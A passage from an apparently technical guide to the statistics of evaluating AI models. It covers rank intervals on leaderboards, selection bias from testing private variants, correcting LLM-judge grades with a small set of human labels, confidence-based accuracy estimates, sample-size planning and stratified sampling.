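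The chatbot leaderboard Arena publishes a simpler "rank spread". A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst rank is the number of models, including itself, whose intervals reach above the lower end of its own. Checking whether two models' intervals overlap is stricter than testing the difference between them directly, but it does not correct for the number of models. On 45 models in Arena's data, Neuhof and Benjamini's intervals matched the spread for about half and were wider for others. OpenAI's o3, in second place, ranged from second to seventh under both methods.

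Xu and colleagues also use their smaller resamples for ranks, which reduces the problem of ties. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders' 80% intervals both run from first to sixth place, and 13 entries share the top tier. At the 95% level, the tier grows to 24 entries.

All these intervals apply only to the tasks already on the leaderboard. Someone with a new task needs a prediction interval, which describes how a model's rank varies from task to task. Neuhof and Benjamini construct one from the model's best and worst plausible ranks on each task, taking a low percentile of the best ranks and a high percentile of the worst. Adding tasks does not necessarily narrow the interval, because a model that is good at algebra and bad at law will still rank differently on the two. On 47 MMLU subjects, they chose settings that guarantee only 45% coverage, because a higher guarantee would have made the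 intervals wider.

### Choosing which score to publish

Selection also distorts a leaderboard when developers test many versions of a model and publish one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard. To measure the effect of luck, they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

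They also simulated the gain from testing many variants, but they report its size inconsistently. It is about 100 points for 10 variants in the summary of results, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the description of the simulation.

In its reply, Arena said that the simulated gain depended on an arbitrarily chosen spread between variants. Arena estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. A rough calculation gives a similar figure of about 14 points. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score on Arena's scale has a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest of 50 identical models' scores would be on average 2.25 standard errors too high.

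The larger simulated gains come mostly from real differences between variants. A developer that publishes the best of 20 different models has a better model, so the bias in its score is smaller than the gain. A rival that could test only one model is still at a disadvantage.

Arena's objection to the experiment with identical copies is weaker. It correctly pointed out that the two scores had overlapping confidence intervals and so differed only by noise, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher-scoring copy.

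Arena also said that the bias fades as new votes arrive. If Arena pools old and new votes, a score based on 3,000 test votes and 2,000 new ones keeps 60% of the original excess, and only a score that excludes the test votes has none. Arena (2026) still allows developers to test several private variants, but marks a score as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after release.

### Reusing one test set

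The calculations for picking the best model assume that the models do not depend on earlier test results. Developers who see a score, change the model and test again break that assumption, and the bias can then grow much faster.

In an extreme example, a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The best sheet scores about 54%. The developer can do better by reversing the answers on every sheet that scored below 50%, which brings the average score of the 100 sheets to about 51.3%. Taking the majority answer to each question then gives a score of about 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 63%. The interval excludes the developer's true accuracy, which is still 50% on new questions.

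Real developers don't submit random answers, but keeping every change that raises the test score has a similar effect. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a partial remedy, a leaderboard called the Ladder. It reports a new score only if that score beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Submitting random answers would then yield almost no information.

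Within a company, the simplest protection is to keep two test sets. Developers use one as often as they like. A separate team uses the other only for release decisions, counts those uses and replaces the set regularly. This adds little expense for a service that already labels new traffic every week. A public benchmark with a few hundred hand-written problems is harder to replace, so its scores become harder to trust the longer developers work on it.

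## When most labels come from a model or are missing

A company whose chatbot answers a million questions a day can perhaps pay people to grade a thousand of the answers. To score the rest, it can have a second language model grade them or average the chatbot's stated confidence in its answers. Either way, the huge sample makes the confidence interval very narrow, but the interval doesn't account for errors in the model's grades or in the stated confidence. A small random sample of human grades can correct for those errors.

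### A narrow interval around the wrong value

Suppose a model grader passes 82% of a million independent answers. The usual formula gives an interval of 82% ± 0.08 points. People then grade a random 1,000 of the same answers:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes** | 750 | 70 |
| **Grader fails** | 30 | 150 |

The grader is too lenient on 7% of the answers and too strict on 3%, so its score is about 4 points too high. People pass 78% of the answers. The error is roughly 50 times the margin of the score's confidence interval.

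The grader's 90% agreement with people is not enough to justify using its verdicts directly, though many researchers would do so. Arawjo simulated comparisons between equally good systems to see how often raw grader scores produce a false difference. On rating scales, the risk was highest when standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often labelled "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent grader adds little noise, so even a slight bias towards one system becomes statistically significant. For pass/fail verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at an agreement score of 0.81.

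### Prediction-powered inference

Let $Y$ be 1 if people pass an answer and 0 if they fail it, and let $F$ be the grader's verdict on the same scale. The true pass rate $\theta$ is the grader's pass rate minus its average error:

$$\theta=\mathrm{E}[Y]=\mathrm{E}[F]-\mathrm{E}[F-Y]$$

The $N$ machine-graded answers give a precise estimate of the first term, and the $n$ answers with human grades give an estimate of the second:

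$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(F_j-Y_j)$$

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this approach for many kinds of estimate. For an average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. If the two samples are independent, their variances add:

$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F)}{N}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(F-Y)}{n}}$$

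In the example, $F-Y$ is 1 for 7% of the answers, −1 for 3% and 0 for the rest. Its average is 0.04 and its variance is $0.10-0.04^2=0.0984$. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1476}{1{,}000{,}000}+\frac{0.0984}{1{,}000}}=0.0099$$

and the corrected estimate is 78% ± 1.9 points. The 1,000 human grades alone would give 78% ± 2.6, so the grader makes them worth about 1,740 grades. The 1,000 answers are also among the million, but this overlap is too small to matter. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the second term, so grading another million answers by machine would not narrow the interval. If answers come in groups, the clustered standard error applies to the differences $F-Y$.

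### When the grader saves no labels

The correction gives a narrower interval than human grades alone only if $\mathrm{Var}(F-Y)$ is smaller than $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. With a true pass rate of 78%, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ is 0.17, so a grader that disagrees with people on more than about 17% of answers usually makes the interval wider. The limit falls to about 5% for a model with a 95% pass rate, so a better model needs a more accurate grader.

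A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar F_N-\bar F_n)$$

Here $\bar Y_n$ and $\bar F_n$ are the averages on the human-graded answers and $\bar F_N$ is the grader's average on all the others. A weight of 0 ignores the grader and a weight of 1 gives the original method. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the best weight is $\mathrm{Cov}(Y,F)/\mathrm{Var}(F)$, which reduces the variance to

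$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and machine grades. In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.75 and $\rho^2$ is 0.48. The interval narrows slightly, from ±1.94 to ±1.85 points, and the 1,000 human grades are now worth about 1,930.

For pass/fail grades, the weighted method reduces to a weighted average of two rates. People accept 91.5% of the answers that the grader passes and 16.7% of those it fails. Weighting these by the grader's pass and fail rates, 82% and 18%, gives 78%. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that no standard method has a smaller variance in large samples.

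Arawjo advises aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and not using the grader if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. At 0.4, using the grader gives about the same precision as having 1.5 times as many human labels.

In large samples, the best weight never does worse than human grades alone, but an analyst has to estimate it from the same scarce labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed scores, the method helps only when the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.03 for 1,000. The usual interval ignores the uncertainty in the weight, so it is narrower than the interval from human labels alone even when the true variance is larger. On protein data with a correlation of 0.81, it contained the true value only 87% of the time with 20 labels. To avoid this, the analyst can estimate the weight on one half of the labels, apply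 it to the other half, swap the halves and average the two results.

### What the correction assumes

**The human-graded answers are a random sample.** Suppose reviewers check 1,000 answers that the grader passed, because those reach customers. They find that 8.5% are wrong, but they never see an answer that the grader wrongly failed. Subtracting 8.5 points from 82% gives 73.5% ± 1.7, an interval that excludes the true 78%. Reviewers can check some kinds of answer more often than others, as long as the team knows each answer's chance of selection and weights the answer by the inverse of that chance.

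The labels used to measure the grader's error must also be separate from any used to tune it. If a team adjusts the prompt until the grader agrees with the 1,000 human grades, its measured error on those answers will be smaller than its error on the rest. Arawjo recommends tuning the grader on a separate set.

**The method assumes that the human reviewers are right.** It estimates the share of answers they would pass, so if they tend to accept wrong answers, the estimate will be too high no matter how many answers they label. Random mistakes also bias the estimate. If reviewers reversed 5% of their verdicts at random, a true pass rate of 78% would be estimated as 75.2% on average, because there are more right answers to reverse than wrong ones.

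### Correcting through the grader's error rates

An older correction, which epidemiologists use for imperfect medical tests, starts from two error rates. The grader in the example passes 96.2% of right answers ($s$) and 31.8% of wrong ones ($\alpha$). Its overall pass rate $p$ is then $s\theta+\alpha(1-\theta)$, which gives

$$\theta=\frac{p-\alpha}{s-\alpha}=\frac{0.82-0.318}{0.962-0.318}=0.78$$

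*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this correction to language-model graders. The correction remains valid when the share of right answers differs between the labelled data and live traffic, provided that the grader's error rates are the same in both. In the example, the interval is ±2.7 points, slightly wider than from the human grades alone. The method uses the labels only to measure the grader and ignores what they show directly about the pass rate. Chen and colleagues prove that, with randomly chosen labels, the method's large-sample variance is always larger than that of prediction-powered inference unless the grader is perfect.

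| Method | Estimate | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 82% | ±0.08 |
| 1,000 human grades alone | 78% | ±2.6 |
| Error-rate correction | 78% | ±2.7 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 78% | ±1.94 |
| The same with the best weight | 78% | ±1.85 |

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, found that the error-rate correction rarely saves labels. Eight models graded each other's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, and only six of the 56 pairings needed fewer human labels than direct grading, even under idealised conditions. The best was GPT-5.5 grading Llama-3.1-8B, where each human label was as informative as 1.45 labels under direct grading. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5 were 84% correct, but using them required four times as many labels as direct grading. GPT-5.5 got about 80% of the questions right, so a grader could be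 right most of the time by marking nearly every answer correct. On MMMU-Pro, which includes images, no pairing saved labels.

Comparing models is riskier, because teams may measure the grader's error rates on one model's answers and reuse them for another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tests this on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, where Gemma 3 12B is truly 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows the results with Mistral Large as the grader.

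| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates shared between models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The grader could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, with a gap $s-\alpha$ of only 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen. The error-rate correction divides by that gap, so a slight mismatch between the models becomes a large error. PPI++ gave the right sign, but its interval still missed the true lead. One set of questions cannot establish a coverage rate, but this result is still good reason to label answers from every model in a comparison and to distrust any estimate that relies on a grader with such a small gap.

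### How corrected intervals performed on human preferences

Chen and colleagues tested coverage on votes from the chatbot leaderboard Arena. They used three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. In each of 1,000 random splits, they treated 10% of the votes as the human labels and checked whether nominal 90% intervals contained the win rate from all the votes.

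The raw grader's intervals had close to 100% coverage when its errors happened to cancel and 0% in several other cases. PPI++ had close to 90% coverage in every case, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The error-rate correction's intervals always covered the true value, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

However, the graders did not reduce the number of human labels needed. The 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ interval. Both graders predicted people's choices on these pairs poorly, so the correction removed their bias without adding useful information.

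Arawjo's simulations covered a wider range of graders and had more favourable results. The corrected tests kept false positives near 5% across 2,046 scenarios per test. Savings grew with the correlation and reached about 2.3 times at a $\rho^2$ of 0.6.

### Disagreement among people and between runs

Human reviewers differ in strictness, and collecting more labels from the same few reviewers does not remove the resulting error. Suppose five people each grade 200 of the 1,000 answers, and their pass rates would vary with a standard deviation of 3 points if they all graded the same answers. This variation contributes a standard error of $3/\sqrt5=1.3$ points. Combined with the 0.99 from the formula, it widens the interval from ±1.9 to about ±3.3. Answers graded by the same reviewer form a cluster, and five clusters are too few to estimate the variation between reviewers well. Spreading the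 work over more people reduces this error, and having two people independently grade a random subset shows how much they disagree. Arawjo asks researchers to publish the agreement between human raters and explain how they combined the ratings.

A preference question may have no right answer. If 60% of people prefer one reply, the goal is to estimate that share, and a grader that always picks the majority's favourite will still differ from 40% of individual votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) therefore concludes that reliable rankings need a continuing supply of human votes, even with a very accurate grader.

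A language-model grader can also give different verdicts on the same answer from run to run. If it grades every answer once, the formula needs no adjustment, because this noise is already part of $\mathrm{Var}(F)$ and $\mathrm{Var}(F-Y)$. Averaging several runs reduces the noise but leaves any bias that the runs share. The model must grade the human-graded answers by the same procedure as the rest. For example, a majority vote of five runs has different error rates from a single run, so it cannot be used to correct single-run verdicts. If the provider updates the grader, the team should also run the new version on the human-graded answers, which requires no new human grading.

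*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses the probabilities from a single run of the grader to build a range for each individual score. The ranges are meant to contain the human score 90% of the time. A team can use wide ranges to decide which answers to send to a person.

### Estimating accuracy without any labels

Sometimes true labels arrive months late or never. For example, a bank that rejects a loan application cannot learn whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. In such cases, a team can use the model's average confidence to estimate its accuracy if the model is calibrated.

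Suppose a model makes 500 independent predictions, 400 with 95% confidence and 100 with 60%. The expected number of right answers is 380 + 60 = 440, or 88%. The actual number follows a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different chances. If $s_i$ is the confidence in prediction $i$, the variance is

$$\sum_i s_i(1-s_i)=400\times0.0475+100\times0.24=43$$

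The standard deviation is 6.6 answers, or 1.3 points, so the 95% interval is 88% ± 2.6 points. This interval is for the accuracy on these 500 predictions, not on the wider population. Software can compute the exact distribution almost instantly.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, tested the interval on simulated predictions that were calibrated by design. Coverage was close to 95% in 10,000 trials for each batch size from 100 to 500, including after a shift towards harder cases.

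The interval accounts for random variation in how many predictions are correct, but not for errors in the model's probabilities. The accuracy estimate is off by the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the live data. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of a million predictions and 85% are correct, the interval is 95% ± 0.04 percentage points, but the estimate is 10 points too high.

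A model that is well calibrated on past data may not be well calibrated on live data. Kivimäki and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier and then raised the share of hard cases from 20% to 60%. In one scenario, a logistic regression had a calibration error of 0.1% after recalibration on the original mix. On the new mix, its accuracy fell from 80.1% to 51.8%, and the accuracy estimate was off by 26.8 points. Gradient-boosted trees stayed calibrated, and their estimates for batches of 500 were off by about 1 point. Across models and shifts, the correlation between the estimation error and the calibration error of recalibrated models was at least 0.98.

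That experiment changed only the mix of inputs. If the right answer for a given input changes, as when a once harmless phrase becomes common in spam, the model's confidence stays the same while its accuracy falls. Monitoring the inputs helps with unfamiliar kinds of data, but only new labels can reveal this kind of change.

Language models' stated confidence is a poor basis for estimating a metric without labels. Choi and colleagues found that all eight models they tested on MMMU-Pro were overconfident on average, by up to 59.6 points. Even Claude Sonnet 5, the best calibrated, had a gap of 10.1 points.

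Confidence can still make estimates from a small number of labels more precise. It can replace $F$ in prediction-powered inference, where the labels correct the overconfidence, or guide which answers people grade. Choi and colleagues sorted GPT-5.5's 8,000 answers on MMLU-Pro into confidence bands, drew a random sample from each band in proportion to its size, and weighted the results by band. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 points, compared with about 2.76 for a simple random sample, which would need roughly 250 labels to do as well. Sampling the same number of answers from every band raised the error to 4.56 points, because it used too many labels on bands that contained few answers.

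## Deciding how much data to collect

An evaluation with too few records will probably miss the improvement that the team hoped to find. A team can avoid this by calculating the number of records beforehand, in three steps:

1. Fix the smallest difference worth acting on.
2. Estimate the variance of the difference from earlier results.
3. Solve for the number of records at which such a difference would usually show up.

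### The sample-size formula

The calculation uses two rates. The false-alarm rate is the chance of declaring a difference when the models are equally good, and most analysts set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference, and the usual target is 80%.

Suppose model B is truly better than model A by $\delta$. The team declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 paired standard errors. The observed gap varies around $\delta$ with a standard deviation of one standard error. A normal variable is higher than the point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time, so $\delta$ must lie 0.84 standard errors above the threshold:

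$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is again B's score on a record minus A's. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\frac{7.85\,\mathrm{Var}(d)}{\delta^2}$$

For a fixed $n$, the first equation gives the minimum detectable difference, which is 2.80 standard errors.

When answers are right or wrong, $\mathrm{Var}(d)$ is almost exactly the share of records on which the models disagree. For two models that disagree on 4% of records:

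| Smallest difference worth acting on | Independent records | Records with a design effect of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12,600 | 37,700 |
| 0.2 points | 78,500 | 235,000 |
| 0.1 points | 314,000 | 942,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of records, and the design effect of the differences $d$ multiplies it.

A common mistake is to collect just enough records for the 95% margin to equal the smallest interesting difference, because a true gap of that size would go undetected half the time. For a difference of 0.2 points, this takes only 38,400 records. The HumanEval figures from Wang in the earlier comparison section are also 95% margins. With 80% power, the detectable gap is about 15.5 points instead of 11 for an unpaired comparison, and 3 to 6 points instead of 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

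Another mistake is to apply the correction for pairing to a formula that includes only one model's variance, which gives about half the number of questions needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* gives the example of two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. The comparison needs 1,028 questions, but the mistaken formula gives 515. The paper also checked the correct formula on three pairs of real models by repeatedly drawing the recommended number of questions. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of the draws.

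Correcting for several comparisons raises the critical value above 1.96. With Holm's procedure on 200 slices, the strictest threshold is 3.66 standard errors, so a slice needs about 2.6 times as many records to have 80% power at that threshold as it would without the correction.

### Where the variance comes from

The best source for $\mathrm{Var}(d)$ is an earlier comparison of similar models, such as the last two versions of a product. Without one, the analyst can use Wang's $p(1-p)$ rule for models from different developers. At 84% accuracy, this rule gives 264,000 records to detect a 0.2-point gap, over three times the figure in the table.

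Assumed but plausible inputs can also help a benchmark designer. Miller assumes a variance of 1/9 and finds that detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, so he suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. The 1/9 comes from the arithmetic error noted earlier. With the correct variance of 1/12, detecting the gap takes 727 questions.

The difference $\delta$ should never come from the results of the evaluation, because power calculated at the observed gap just restates the p-value. The observed gap can still show whether a benchmark is big enough to support the rankings people draw from it. *Resolution Diagnostics* divides the actual number of questions by the number needed to detect a gap as large as the observed one. This ratio was below 1 for four of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions. It was about one half for Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B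 on HellaSwag, where the p-value was a borderline 0.049.

### More questions, more sources or more answers

A budget can pay for new questions, new independent sources such as users or templates, or repeated answers to the same questions. Miller's formula separates the variance of the difference into sampling noise $\omega^2$ and the two models' answer noise:

$$\mathrm{Var}(d)=\omega^2+\frac{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}{K}$$

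where $K$ is the number of answers per question. In his example, a test has 198 questions, $\omega^2$ is 1/9 and each model's answer noise is 1/6. Miller reports that ten answers per question reduce the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Recomputing with his formula gives values 0.1 higher:

| Answers per question | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 |
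| 2 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 8.8 |
| 10 | 7.6 |
| Unlimited | 6.6 |

Ten answers to each of 198 questions make 1,980 answers per model. One answer to each of 1,980 questions would reduce the detectable difference to 4.2 points, so new questions are better if they are free.

Repeats become worthwhile when questions are expensive to write or check. Let $r$ be the ratio of answer noise to sampling noise, $(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/\omega^2$. If a new question costs $c_q$ and one more answer from each model costs $c_a$, the variance for a fixed budget is proportional to

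$$\left(1+\frac{r}{K}\right)(c_q+Kc_a)$$

which is smallest at $K=\sqrt{r\,c_q/c_a}$. In Miller's example $r$ is 3, so ten answers are the best choice if a question costs about 33 times as much as a pair of answers. Once $K$ reaches $4r$, even unlimited further answers would narrow the interval by only about 11%, and this is a sensible point to stop.

Published advice on repeats seems contradictory because $r$ depends on whether the team scores one model or compares two. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by at most 14% for the median model's score and 23% for the most variable model's. More repeats would help little here because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems.

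Wang's advice to average answers applies to paired comparisons, where sampling noise is smaller. The median $r$ for a single model in the data from Zhou and colleagues is 0.34. If two such models' average scores on each question are correlated at 0.9, $r$ for their difference is 0.34/(1 − 0.9) = 3.4, and unlimited repeats would halve the interval's width. At a correlation of 0.5, they would narrow it by 23%. In an extreme case from Wang, two models started training from the same checkpoint, and sampling noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of answer noise. Averaging 36 answers per question would then reduce the detectable gap to about a quarter of its original size.

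Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would probably leave more answer noise for repeats to remove. They recommend starting with a pilot of two or three runs per problem to measure both kinds of noise, then using the rest of the budget on more problems. Always repeating every question can be wasteful. On MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that the choice of questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation planned from a 30-question pilot. That allocation first used all the available questions, then varied the prompt wording.

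When a score describes performance on a fixed benchmark, its only uncertainty comes from randomness in the model's answers. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) builds confidence intervals for such scores from the disagreement between runs of the same task. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, its intervals were narrower in 15 of 16 configurations, by a median of 30.6%, than those from running every task the same number of times.

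**Sources.** The same reasoning applies to several records from one source. With a correlation of $\rho$ within sources, the best number of records per source is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a new source}}{\text{cost of a record}}}$$

If a new source costs 20 times as much as another record from an existing source, this gives about 19 records per user at $\rho=0.05$, but only two or three variants per template at the 0.74 that Qiu measured for mathematics templates. Qiu's pilot method can also compare specific plans. For a 100-problem test with a target standard deviation of 4 points, it predicted 3.9 points with 50 templates and 6.4 with 20, so only the 50-template plan would meet the target. The pilot took 2,560 model calls and the evaluation took 1,600, so the pilot is worth running only if several evaluations can use its results.

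### Stratified sampling

A random sample may happen to contain too many easy questions. Stratified sampling prevents this by dividing the population into groups called strata, such as topics, and drawing a fixed number from each. If stratum $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the population, mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$, and the overall mean is $\mu$, a simple random sample has variance

$$\frac1n\left[\sum_k w_k\sigma_k^2+\sum_k w_k(\mu_k-\mu)^2\right]$$

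Sampling each stratum in proportion to its share of the data removes the variance between strata. Suppose a model gets 95% of the questions right in one half of a test and 65% in the other. Treating the halves as strata reduces the variance per record from 0.16 to 0.1375, so the same precision requires 14% fewer labels.

Stratified sampling saves more data when the strata differ more. *Advancing Relevance Measurement with Vision-Language Models for Web-Scale Search* (Wang, Whitworth et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest stratifies search queries by topic and popularity. With 2,000 queries, stratification reduced the standard error from 0.184 to 0.096, which would otherwise take about 3.7 times as many queries. Stratification and larger samples, which became affordable when a model replaced human raters, together lowered the minimum detectable difference from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less. In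 a paired comparison, stratification helps only if the gap between the models varies across strata.

Stratified sampling gives a valid estimate even when the strata are inaccurate, though it then saves fewer labels. Choi and colleagues grouped examples into bands by model confidence, and this gives a sound estimate even for an overconfident model because sampling within each band is random.

### Oversampling rare cases

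When errors or positives are rare, proportional sampling spends nearly all the labels on ordinary records. A team can label the rare or suspicious records more often, provided that every record has a known, nonzero chance $\pi_i$ of selection. Each labelled record then counts with weight $1/\pi_i$:

$$\text{estimated rate}=\frac1N\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $y_i$ is 1 for an error. For precision and recall, the analyst replaces each count with a sum of weights.

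Suppose a model has scored a million records and the team can label 2,000 of them. The model is uncertain about 20,000 records.

| Group | Records | True error rate | Labels | Weight | Errors found on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 20,000 | 20% | 400 | 50 | 80 |
| Other | 980,000 | 0.1% | 1,600 | 612.5 | 1.6 |

The weighted estimate averages (80 × 50 + 1.6 × 612.5)/1,000,000 = 0.5%, which is the true rate. Without weights it would be 4.1%. The standard error comes from the strata:

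$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\sigma_k^2}{n_k}}$$

The standard error here is 0.087 points, compared with 0.157 for 2,000 random labels, so random sampling would need about 3.3 times as many labels to match this design. The split is close to the optimal one, in which each $n_k$ is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$. However, each error in the large group adds 0.06 points to the estimate, and the sample will contain only one or two of them. The normal interval is therefore unreliable. Labeling more examples from that group would fix this.

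*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) combines stratification with oversampling of likely errors within each stratum. On an image classifier with a 1% error rate, 100 labels gave a mean squared error about nine times lower than random sampling. On a credit model with a 19% error rate, the gain with 500 labels was only 1.42 times. Stratification also protected against bad guesses about where the errors were. On a breast cancer dataset, oversampling alone did slightly worse than random sampling, but adding strata made it 1.65 times as efficient. On a set of handwritten digits, however, oversampling alone did better than the combination.

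Stratified sampling suits recall particularly well, because the number of positives in the sample limits how accurately recall can be estimated. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a text classifier with a rare target topic and found that drawing 60 texts from each of ten score bands made the variance of recall almost three times smaller than random sampling did. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026), a subset of money-laundering data, keeps every illicit transaction and samples only the legitimate ones. It therefore gives the same recall as the full test set, but precision still depends on which legitimate transactions are sampled.

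### Evaluating with fewer examples

Running every new model on a large benchmark is expensive, so several methods predict the full score from a small subset of questions. *Scales++* (2025) chooses questions by the cognitive demands they make. With 0.25% of the questions on the Open LLM Leaderboard, its predictions were off by 3.2% on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, a 2% sample had an average error of 2.9%. If the errors are roughly normal, an average error of 3.2 points corresponds to a 95% margin of about ±8. That is useful for a first impression but not for choosing between models with similar scores.

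Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, tested how often small subsets of a benchmark rank two models in the same order as the full benchmark. With ten questions from MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing the questions reached 80% agreement for models less than 3.5 points apart. With 25 questions, 51% of the comparisons among 32 similar models with 8 billion parameters were too close to rank reliably. From about 250 questions, random sampling did about as well as the other methods, and subsets could reliably rank models about 2 points apart.

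Ranking two models correctly 80% of the time requires a true gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while detecting a significant difference with 80% power requires 2.80, so for the same gap, 80% power takes about 11 times as many questions.

*MINCE* (2026) selects questions in a simple way and focuses on how many to include. It simulates subsets of different sizes using results from seven models and picks the size beyond which more questions hardly reduce the worst error. Its average error was 12 times lower than that of an earlier method, tinyBenchmarks, on MMLU and 3.3 times lower on GSM8K. All these methods predict the score on the full benchmark, so their error does not include the benchmark's own sampling noise.

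### What to report beside a score

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error with each score. Zhou and colleagues add the two variance components from repeated runs, and Wang asks leaderboards to release results for each question, ideally with several answers to each. The checklist below combines these recommendations with the requirements from earlier sections. The example continues the comparison of two models on 10,000 records.

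| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| The population that the score is meant to describe | Questions from the product's users |
| Numbers of records and independent units | 10,000 questions from 10,000 users |
| The score, with a labelled interval and its method | 84.6%, 95% Wilson interval 83.9% to 85.3% |
| Answers per question, and both variance components if there are several | One answer |
| Model settings, inference engine, resource limits and dates | Temperature 1, engine version, test week |
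| The paired difference, its interval and the correlation | 0.6 points, 95% interval 0.2 to 1.0, correlation 0.85 |
| The smallest difference worth acting on and the minimum detectable difference | 0.5 points, fixed in advance, and 0.56 points |
| How records entered the sample, with any weights | Simple random sample |
| Who or what supplied the labels, and how many came from people | All from people |
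| Numbers of models, slices and looks at the data, with any correction | Two models, no slices, one look |
| Scores for each record, with identifiers | A file that others can use for paired comparisons |
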